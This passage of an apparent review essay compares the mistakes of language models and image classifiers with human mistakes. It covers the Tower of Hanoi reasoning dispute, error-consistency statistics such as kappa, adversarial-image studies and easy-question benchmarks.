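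Asking for the next letter does not rule out this explanation, because it involves only one step. GPT-4's success with code doesn't fully confirm it either, because a model that can run programs could use them for other parts of the puzzle besides counting. Researchers could offer a narrower aid by printing each letter's position next to it, as in "x = 1, y = 2". If the failures came from locating letters, this should remove most of them. People could be given the same numbered list.

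People have to count steps too, but Millière and Rathkopf suggest that they find this easier because they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The same printed text may therefore be an easier test for people than for models. Whether counting is separate from analogical reasoning depends partly on how we define analogy. If analogy means only noticing that the last letter moves forward by two, counting is clearly separate. If it also includes making that move correctly in a new alphabet, a model that cannot count lacks part of the ability.

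### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least

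*2ⁿ − 1*

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Checker Jumping involves swapping two rows of checkers. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero, starting at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues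 concluded that such models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to the original paper, argues that the tests did not separate reasoning from typing, because a model may know how to solve a puzzle but be unable to print the whole solution. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, yet the program marked models as failing when they did not solve them. The reply's acknowledgements credit Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

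Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version. They dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which need a boat that holds four people instead of the three they had allowed. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. If each move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. Eight disks need only about 2,500, so the limit cannot explain the original collapse. The first mistakes also came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks.

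A long solution can still produce a collapse without any limit on output. If a solver makes each move correctly with probability 1 − *ε*, and never notices a slip, then

*chance of a perfect solution = (1 − ε)^moves*

With a slip on 1% of moves, the results would be:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

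If a model slipped at a constant, fairly low rate, it would appear to lose its ability suddenly at about eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token, which removes the random draw. Its performance still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. The random draw therefore didn't cause the collapse, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong. A constant rate doesn't fit all of their data, though. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, so its slips seem to have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

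River Crossing is better evidence for their case. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, so a solver who slips on 1% of moves would still have a 90% chance of success. The models mostly failed anyway, and Claude typically went wrong after about four moves. Neither typing nor accumulated slips can explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the failure is a real weakness, but it depends more on familiarity than on the number of steps.

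They also gave the models a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Having the method should have helped if the difficulty had been in discovering it.

Shojaee and colleagues judged the models against a program that never makes a mistake, and gave none of the puzzles to people. A person who had to type 255 moves as bracketed lists of numbers, with no disks to look at, would probably make mistakes too, which would be easy to test. Until someone does, the experiment is evidence about the limits of certain models in early 2025, but not evidence that those limits are lower than people's or that the models' errors are non-human.

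### Testing an excuse

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the reply that their models had misunderstood the task. They argued that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could ever count against the claim that models have human-like language, and the burden of proof would shift to those who doubt it. This objection is serious because every test makes some demand besides the ability it measures, so a defender can always blame a model's failure on one of those other demands.

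An auxiliary demand is only a good excuse if removing it removes the error. The defender should name the demand and predict the result before running the new test, then change that feature alone. If the error persists, the excuse has failed. People should take both versions as well, since a change that helps everyone equally doesn't explain why the model did worse. The share of the original gap that the demand accounts for is

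*[(M₁ − M₀) − (P₁ − P₀)] / (P₀ − M₀)*

where *M* is the model's accuracy, *P* is people's accuracy, and 0 and 1 stand for the test before and after the change. Suppose that removing a demand raises a model from 60% to 85% and people from 90% to 93%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 8, and the demand accounts for 73% of it. The calculation is less informative if people start near 100%, because they then have no room to improve.

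Some of the excuses in these disputes pass the test for models, while others fail:

| Suspected demand | Change | Result for models | Did people take both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orientation (nested sentences) | A few examples first | Chinchilla does at least as well as people | No, but their early answers were near chance |
| Free-form answers (grammaticality) | Choice of C or N | "Yes" bias goes in three of four models; two stay near chance | No, they always had two options |
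| Counting (analogies) | Permission to run code | GPT-4 reaches roughly human level | No |
| Finding the method (puzzles) | Method supplied | No improvement | No people tested |
| Random draws (puzzles) | Most probable token each time | Collapse remains | Not applicable |

Some excuses for a model's errors fail, so a result can count against a model, which Dentella and colleagues worried was impossible. But nobody in these disputes gave people both versions of the test, so it is uncertain how much of each gap between people and models the task demand explains.

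Even when a test succeeds, its data cannot settle whether the demand was separate from the ability. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking at causes, and count a demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. That is hard to establish from answers alone, so they recommend studying the model's internal workings alongside its behaviour. Outsiders often cannot do this with commercial models. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed the means of obtaining arbitrary word probabilities from one of its models.

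### Help that people did not have

Removing an obstacle for a model can also give it an advantage. Examples may clarify the task, but they may also give away the answer. If every example of a nested sentence has the same arrangement of singular and plural nouns as the test sentence, a model could copy the verbs without working out which noun goes with which verb. One safeguard is to use examples with a different structure from the test items. If accuracy rises as much as it does with matching examples, the examples probably helped by making the task clear. People can learn from examples too, and the Italian students had hundreds of corrected sentences to learn from.

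Researchers can also help a model without intending to, by trying many prompts and reporting the best. Imagine a model that is right half the time whatever the prompt, on a test of 100 yes-or-no items. The standard error of each score is

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points*

If the errors are independent from one prompt to the next, the best of 20 prompts will score about 59% on average by luck. People usually get one set of instructions. Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring accuracy on another, and by piloting the human instructions with equal care.

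The same problem is more serious with tools. Shojaee and colleagues did not let models write programs for their puzzles, because standard solutions are probably in the training data and a model could reproduce one without following its logic. They compare this to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly. This is reasonable for measuring unaided reasoning, but "unaided" means something different for people and models. A model that writes out its reasoning has something like scrap paper, so people should get paper too. If the model can run code, the fair comparison is with people who can use a computer.

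Models may also have an advantage because they have already seen the test questions. Human scores can help detect this by indicating how difficult the questions are. Shojaee and colleagues compared two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Human competitors scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, yet the models did worse on them. One explanation, which neither set of scores would have suggested alone, is that the 2024 questions had leaked into the models' training data.

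How much help is fair depends on the claim. To show that a model cannot do something, researchers should check that it still fails with every reasonable form of help. To show that it makes an error in ordinary use, they should give it the question as users would type it, and give human participants the same words with no more preparation. A model that needs three worked examples to get a question right has the ability, but someone who types in only the question will still get the wrong answer.

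## Measuring whether people and models make the same mistakes

In the MADQA test, people or AI agents search 800 PDF documents to answer questions such as how much excess permit revenue Minnesota collected from 2014 to 2019. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the best agents were as accurate as people but correctly answered largely different questions.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They reserved 100 of the test set's 500 places for questions that no model could solve at the time, and people may well be able to solve some of those. Even so, the difference was not visible in the equal scores, and only an item-by-item comparison can reveal it. There are several ways to make that comparison.

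### Five kinds of match

| Kind of match | What researchers compare | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | How many items each gets wrong | Which items |
| Same items hard | The order of items from easiest to hardest | How hard they are, and whether individuals fail together |
| Failure on the same items | How often both fail an item, beyond chance | Which wrong answer they give |
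| Same wrong answer | The answers they give when both are wrong | How common that answer is among people |
| Same spread of answers | The share of people, and of model runs, giving each answer | How anyone arrived at the answer |

To check whether people and a model find the same items hard, researchers rank the items by the share of people who solve them, rank them again by how often the model does, and calculate

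*ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. This rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose that 95%, 90%, 70%, 50% and 20% of people solve five items, and a model solves them in 60%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 5% of its runs. The correlation is 1, although the model is much less accurate. If the model's results on the easiest and hardest items changed places, the correlation would be −0.6 and the model's accuracy would stay the same.

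Test designers would like to use language models to estimate how hard new exam questions are, so many studies have compared which questions models and people find difficult. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises this research and reports that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. They are worse at estimating how hard questions are in absolute terms. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the items ranged from −2 to 2. In another, ten models underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil.

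Very strong models can solve items that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on Dutch word puzzles, using three human judgments per puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong, and the researchers could not find a single reason for this. Three judgments are a rough guide to difficulty, because even if half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people will all miss it one time in eight.

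A correlation between averages is also weak evidence about individuals. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model answered survey questions in place of human participants. Its average answers to 133 questions correlated with people's averages at 0.77, but it did not reproduce the answers of particular people. Training on the same studies can also raise the correlation. Another model, trained on survey data, reached 0.91 on the studies it had trained on and 0.50 on others.

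### Error consistency

Error consistency is a stricter measure, because it compares two test-takers on every item. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) for comparing people with image classifiers. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure how much two raters agree.

Two test-takers agree on an item, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Some agreement will occur by chance. If their accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors are unrelated, then

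*expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Kappa is the agreement above this level, as a share of the most there could be:

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Suppose that a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 items right. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Now suppose that the actual results are these:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
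|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 items, so

*κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5*

They failed 12 of the same items, compared with the four expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if they had failed exactly the same 20 items, and −0.25 if they had never failed the same item.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two test-takers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement. Kappa would be 0.5 if the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on half the items and answered the rest independently.

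Some items are harder for everyone, and that alone makes kappa positive, even if nobody copied. If half the items on a test are so easy that nobody misses them, and two test-takers each have an independent 60% chance of getting each of the other items right, both will average 80% accuracy. They will both be right or both be wrong on 76% of the test on average, which gives a kappa of 0.25. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that on one set of language items, all 32 models disagreed with the answer key on the same 38 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper notes that differences in difficulty can cause this clustering, so the clustering does not establish that the models share a flaw.

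Even a kappa of 1 would not show that two systems use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues compare such systems to two sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same list. They consider consistent errors necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. But consistent errors are not always necessary either. If two people used an identical method and each slipped at random on 20% of the items, their kappa would be about zero. A low kappa is evidence of different strategies only if the errors come from the strategies and not from lapses.

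### Where kappa breaks down

Kappa becomes unstable when test-takers make few errors. Suppose a person and a model each miss one item out of 100. Kappa is 1 (perfect consistency) if they miss the same item and −0.01 (almost none) if they miss different ones. If only one of them misses an item, kappa is exactly 0, and if neither does, it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This is a problem for comparisons with current models, which get nearly everything right on many older tests.

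Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. Take the person who gets 90 items out of 100 right and the model that gets 70, and suppose that the model misses all ten of the person's items plus 20 others. Their errors overlap as much as they possibly can, yet

*κ = (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.41*

A low kappa can therefore simply mean that one test-taker is more accurate than the other. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing items that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results regardless of the model's accuracy.

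Small samples are another source of error. In the example with a kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval is about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 1,000 items per test-taker, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

### Comparing people with each other

A model's kappa with people means little unless we know how consistent people are with each other. If two people typically reach 0.33, a model that reaches 0.33 with a person is as similar to that person as another person would be. The ceiling for the comparison is therefore the average kappa between people, rather than 1, which no human reaches.

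Researchers have to measure the ceiling on the same items under the same conditions, using individuals' answers, since a majority vote hides individual errors. They can also test the same people twice to see how consistent each person is. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, participants' accuracy on the first and second presentation of the same prompts correlated at only 0.60.

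### People and image classifiers

In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed in 2020, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and assigned it to one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The models were convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One, CORnet-S, imitates features of the primate visual system. Ten people and all the networks classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

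| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.08 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

CORnet-S's errors were no more like people's than the ordinary networks' errors were, and they were very similar to those of ResNet-50. Consistency between networks and people was also near zero on line drawings. It was higher on silhouettes, where more accurate networks made errors more like people's. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

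Differences in accuracy probably account for some of the gap. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and two test-takers with those scores can't have a kappa above 0.56. That limit is still far above zero, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low consistency partly to accuracy. In its own comparison, which used brain data from monkeys, kappa averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys and was 0.22 between the monkeys.

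*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who classified images from 17 sets of distorted or unusual images and gave 85,120 answers in total. The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most sets, although people might have done better with more than a fifth of a second per image. The consistency between models' errors and people's had improved much less. On 12 sets, the more accurate models were no more consistent with people than the others. On the other five, including sketches and silhouettes, consistency rose almost in step with accuracy, and models trained on hundreds of millions of images came closest to people. On sketches, a few of these models made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks.

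Some of this contrast may come from how kappa is calculated, since the highest possible kappa rises as the model's accuracy gets closer to people's. On the five sets where consistency improved, people were more accurate than the models, so better models came closer to people's accuracy. Models had already passed people's accuracy on the other 12, and further improvement widened the gap.

Training data seemed to affect whether networks made the same errors more than network design did. Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks with the same design, trained on very different images, were less consistent with each other than two networks with very different designs trained on the same images. They suggest that networks learn whatever shortcuts a dataset contains, such as a texture that usually appears with a certain object. If so, models may share errors because they were trained on the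 same images rather than because machine vision differs from human vision.

Klein and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the models' scores in the 2021 data, and the main result held: people were more consistent with each other than the models were with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second in consistency with people. We can therefore conclude that these classifiers made different errors from people, but usually not that one was more human-like than the next.

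### Giving the same wrong answer

Kappa counts two test-takers as agreeing if both are wrong, even if one calls a picture of a dog a chair and the other calls it a car. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that counts such answers as disagreement. It can use the probabilities a model assigns to each option or just the answers themselves.

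Return to the person and the model who each get 80 out of 100 items right and fail 12 of the same ones. If the test has four options, their answers should coincide by chance on

*0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 ≈ 65%*

of the items, because there are three wrong options to choose from. If they give the same wrong answer on all 12 shared failures, they coincide on 84% of the test and the new measure is 0.54. If they do so on only four of the 12, they coincide on 76% and it falls to 0.31. Kappa is 0.5 in both cases.

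Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. For 71 models on the academic test MMLU, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but it also rose with accuracy between models from different companies.

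Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly keyed question appear to share a mistake. Suppose that 2% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and that the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each know 70% of the answers would then choose the same option on 38% of the questions that both are marked wrong on, and two that each know 90% would do so on 68%. An estimated 6.5% of MMLU questions contain some kind of error, so the effect is probably not negligible. Tempting wrong options and overlapping training data are other likely causes.

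These results concern models only. To find out whether a model's errors are like people's, researchers would have to compare how often a model and a person choose the same wrong answer with how often two people do. This comparison is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers. On a question with two options, like the one about the car wash, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. In puzzles where the solver draws a whole grid, two identical wrong grids are unlikely to be a coincidence. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the mistaken rule behind such grids.

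The strictest test compares a model's answers to each item with the full distribution of human answers. A model can share people's most common mistake and still fail this test if it makes that mistake every time when only some people do.

### Can people guess what a fooled machine sees?

Adversarial images are pictures altered or generated to make an image classifier give a wrong label. Some are ordinary photographs with small changes, such as a daisy that a network labels as a jaguar. Others, known as fooling images, look like abstract patterns or television static, but a network may label them as a bagel or a robin with very high confidence. Many researchers took these errors as proof that networks process images very differently from people, assuming that people would never give the same labels, though hardly anyone had tested this.

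Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a network's labels for such images. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answers. In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

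A person might pick the network's label over a random one just by noticing that a blob is the colour of a bagel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "pinwheel", and people still preferred the first choice. They then offered all 48 labels at once. In one version, they did not mention the machine and just asked "What is this?" About 90% of participants chose the network's labels more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even images like these.

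Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to the 90%. A person choosing at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. Anyone with two matches or more therefore counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues reported the average agreement instead:

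| Images | Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | Match a label to one of 8 images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Guess the machine's digit from 9 | 16% | 11% |
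| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

Counting participants shows that the agreement is real, since 90% is far above the 45% that blindfolded people would reach, but the averages show that it is mostly small.

They also suggest how people managed it. If participants had recognised some images and guessed on the rest, the share they recognised would be

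*(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)*

For the same images, this gives 48% with two labels but only 8% with 48. People can't have recognised half of the images in one task and a twelfth in the other. They more likely used rough cues such as colour to rule out bad options, which is easy when the only alternative is a random label.

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people's agreement with a network on fooling images depends on the alternative labels they are offered. One image contains a glowing orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". People were offered volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which could have such a curve. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network chose among 1,000 labels, including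 the plausible alternatives, and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

The researchers chose the rival labels by eye, and agreement should fall towards chance if the rivals fit an image as well as the network's label does. The result therefore shows only that people didn't see enough to single out the network's label, and they may still have seen some of what the network used. The network's confidence is also hard to compare with the share of people who chose a label. Zhou and Firestone point out that a network's last step typically turns its scores into probabilities in a way that can make a modest lead look like near certainty, and that the same conversion could make people's votes look very confident too.

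Agreement also depended on the images. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of five fooling images looked most and least like the object. Agreement was well above chance with the best images and below chance with the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. In another experiment they generated new static images, and people matched none of them to the network's label more often than chance. Some images in the original set were hardly adversarial, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that did look like a chainlink fence.

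### What each design can show

People can guess a machine's answer without being inclined to make the same mistake, just as a teacher may predict that a child will write 7 + 5 = 11 without being tempted to write it. In the experiment with altered digits, Zhou and Firestone asked people which digit they would have picked if they could not give their first impression. People's success at matching the network's answer shows that the alteration contains a visible trace of the wrong digit, but their first impression was still the right digit. Judged by what people ordinarily answer, the network's error remains non-human.

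| Design | What above-chance agreement can show |
|---|---|
| Guess the machine's label, random alternative | The image has some visible feature that fits the label |
| Guess the machine's label, similar alternatives | The features point to that label over close rivals |
| "What is this?", fixed list of labels | Some people choose the label themselves when they have to choose one |
| Name the image freely | People make the same mistake without help |

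The "What is this?" experiment comes closest to testing whether people seldom give the network's answer. On average, about one answer in ten matched the network's, which is five times the chance rate. Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the images, but they argue that the comparison is fair because the network must also pick a label from a list. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, whereas the network cannot make this distinction. On this view, some of its strange answers result from the response format and are weak evidence of how it sees.

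The two teams also disagree about images that people fail to decipher. In a famous example, tiny changes to every pixel make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone attribute people's failure here to the limits of human eyesight, which would make it a matter of performance rather than of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, which people can see perfectly well. This is a good answer for visible changes, but it doesn't explain the panda example. An experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, which both papers discuss, suggests that such tiny changes can affect people too. When people saw altered images for less than a tenth of a second, they were slightly more likely to make the network's mistake, although their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

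Neither team used free naming to measure agreement. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each image, but only to find good alternatives to the network's label. Free naming was impossible for the classifiers of the time because they could only choose from a fixed list of labels. Current models can describe a picture without such a list, so researchers could now ask people and models the same open question and compare their wrong answers directly.

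## Errors that people rarely make

If nearly everyone can answer a question, a model's wrong answer to it is a good candidate for a non-human error. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) gives the familiar example of a model that can solve a complex differential equation but may also answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. This mistake may not be rare among people. Children who are learning decimals often make it because 11 is greater than 9, and in software version numbers 2.11 does come after 2.9. A stronger case needs evidence that people can answer the question and seldom give the model's answer.

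### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, consists of questions meant to be easy for anyone. One asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from chatbot mistakes that had spread on social media, identified the simple skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is subject to the usual selection effect. A question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

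The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model attempts each prompt four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96 to 98% of single runs. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. All five could solve every family in four tries, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

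The drop from 97% to 85.8% is smaller than it would be if the models slipped at random. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently, would get 16 in a row only

*0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%*

of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in a limited number of families, which the models get wrong again and again while handling the rest reliably.

People do less well on the exam than its name suggests. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, at least three of four raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored 5 to 7 points higher on a single run. The question sets differ slightly, because the models' scores include the variants. But the selection of questions favoured people and disadvantaged models, and a seed stayed in only if most raters solved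 it.

Requiring three correct answers out of four is also a loose test of whether people find a question easy. A question that only 70% of people can solve has a 65% chance of passing. If the 90.8% refers to the final set, about 50 of the 136 seeds got one wrong answer from the four raters. Those answers might be slips, or they might reflect a different reading of the question. For instance, it is unclear which mugs count as "in the forefront".

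We also can't tell from the raters' single attempts how people would do on the family measure. If people made mistakes at random on 9.2% of answers, they would get 16 in a row right 21% of the time. If anyone who missed a seed always missed the whole family, and nobody missed anything else, they would score about 91%. The weakest model's 18.6% falls just below this range, but the top models' 85.8% falls within it, so the exam doesn't establish that the best models are less reliable than people.

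Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts, or 28 families if each is complete, so anyone could narrow the range by having people answer all four prompts in each family. The repeats would need to be spread over several days so that people didn't answer from memory.

### Errors in seeing

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Only 58% of the prompts contain an image, so models failed on those prompts about twice as often as on the text-only ones.

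Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. Guo and colleagues likewise report that more deliberation and the use of tools each improved scores only modestly on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of what a picture implies. This suggests that the models often fail to extract the relevant information from the picture, and that further reasoning cannot recover what they missed.

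People also miscount, especially when they only glance at a crowded picture. But a person with unlimited time can point to each mug in turn, so an attentive adult seems unlikely to miscount a handful of them repeatedly. Humanity's Sixth Sense provides better evidence, because people could have shared at most about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's failures on that test. The test used selected items and a narrow group of annotators, but its result comes closer than any other for a recent leading model to showing that people seldom give the model's answer.

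### Who kissed whom

Errors in understanding plain sentences would be more surprising, since these models learn from language. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues wrote 40 questions about short texts. One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The texts use common verbs and proper names, with no pronouns or negation. Critics of the group's earlier work had objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is an unusual demand, so this time the researchers asked only about content.

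Four hundred native English speakers and seven models (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral, and Google's Bard and Gemini) answered each question three times. The models were tested in December 2023, except for Gemini, which was tested in February 2024 for a revised version of the paper. Half of the people were told to answer in one word, as were the models in a separate round.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Bard was below chance. The researchers' statistical model implies these rates for a typical person or language model on a typical question:

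| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, any length | 96% | 44% |
| Accurate, one word | 95% | 69% |
| Same answer three times, any length | 91% | 71% |
| Same answer three times, one word | 90% | 80% |

The instruction to answer in one word cut the accuracy gap between people and models from 52 points to 26. Unlike the experiments on nested sentences, grammar and analogies, this study tested both people and models with and without the instruction, so we can attribute about half of the gap to the freedom to write at length. The instruction didn't improve people's accuracy because they all answered in one word anyway.

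Models' long answers often contained irrelevant or contradictory statements, and a long answer has more room for errors. The scoring may also have contributed, because in the one-word condition a model that began with "yes" and then contradicted itself still got credit if "yes" was correct. The researchers were lenient in the other condition too, accepting replies that contained no clear error but never quite answered the question.

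The models' instability is harder to attribute to format. Someone who flipped a coin each time would give the same answer three times in a row on 25% of questions. Bard did so on 66% and Falcon on 83%, so the models weren't guessing, but they changed their answers more often than people did. Consistent answers weren't always correct, since Gemini was fairly consistent in giving wrong ones. People had the advantage of being able to remember their earlier answers, as the whole session took them a median of 13.4 minutes. A model can't do this if each question starts a new conversation.

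The answer key is mostly sound, although half of its answers depend on an assumption. One text reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The key's answer is "no", which assumes that the text mentions every kiss. The researchers note that some people may consider kissing mutual and answer "yes". Such readings probably explain some of the human errors, but they can't explain why a model would do no better than chance.

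After reading that "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini said it was impossible to know whether Franck had been read to, partly because it lacked information about the reading material. The answer is explicit in the text. Dentella and colleagues call errors like this distinctly non-human, and an attentive person seems unlikely to make this one. But all but 51 of the 400 people in the experiment made at least one mistake, and because they gave one-word answers, the reasons for their mistakes are unknown.

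In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 rejected the sentence "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" and offered a correction in which the nurse hired the patient. The sentence is grammatical, but people often misjudge doubly nested sentences, so the rejection is not unusual. The researchers say no person would produce that correction. They may well be right, but they didn't ask any people to correct the sentence.

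The comprehension study is nevertheless one of the best-designed comparisons of its kind, with simple questions, an attention check, repeated answers from both people and models, and both answer formats. It is strong evidence that 2023 models made errors that people rarely made on plain sentences. All seven models are long out of date, and ChatGPT-4 was already well ahead of the others, so the result can't be applied to current models without a new test.

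### Reading more into a sentence than it says

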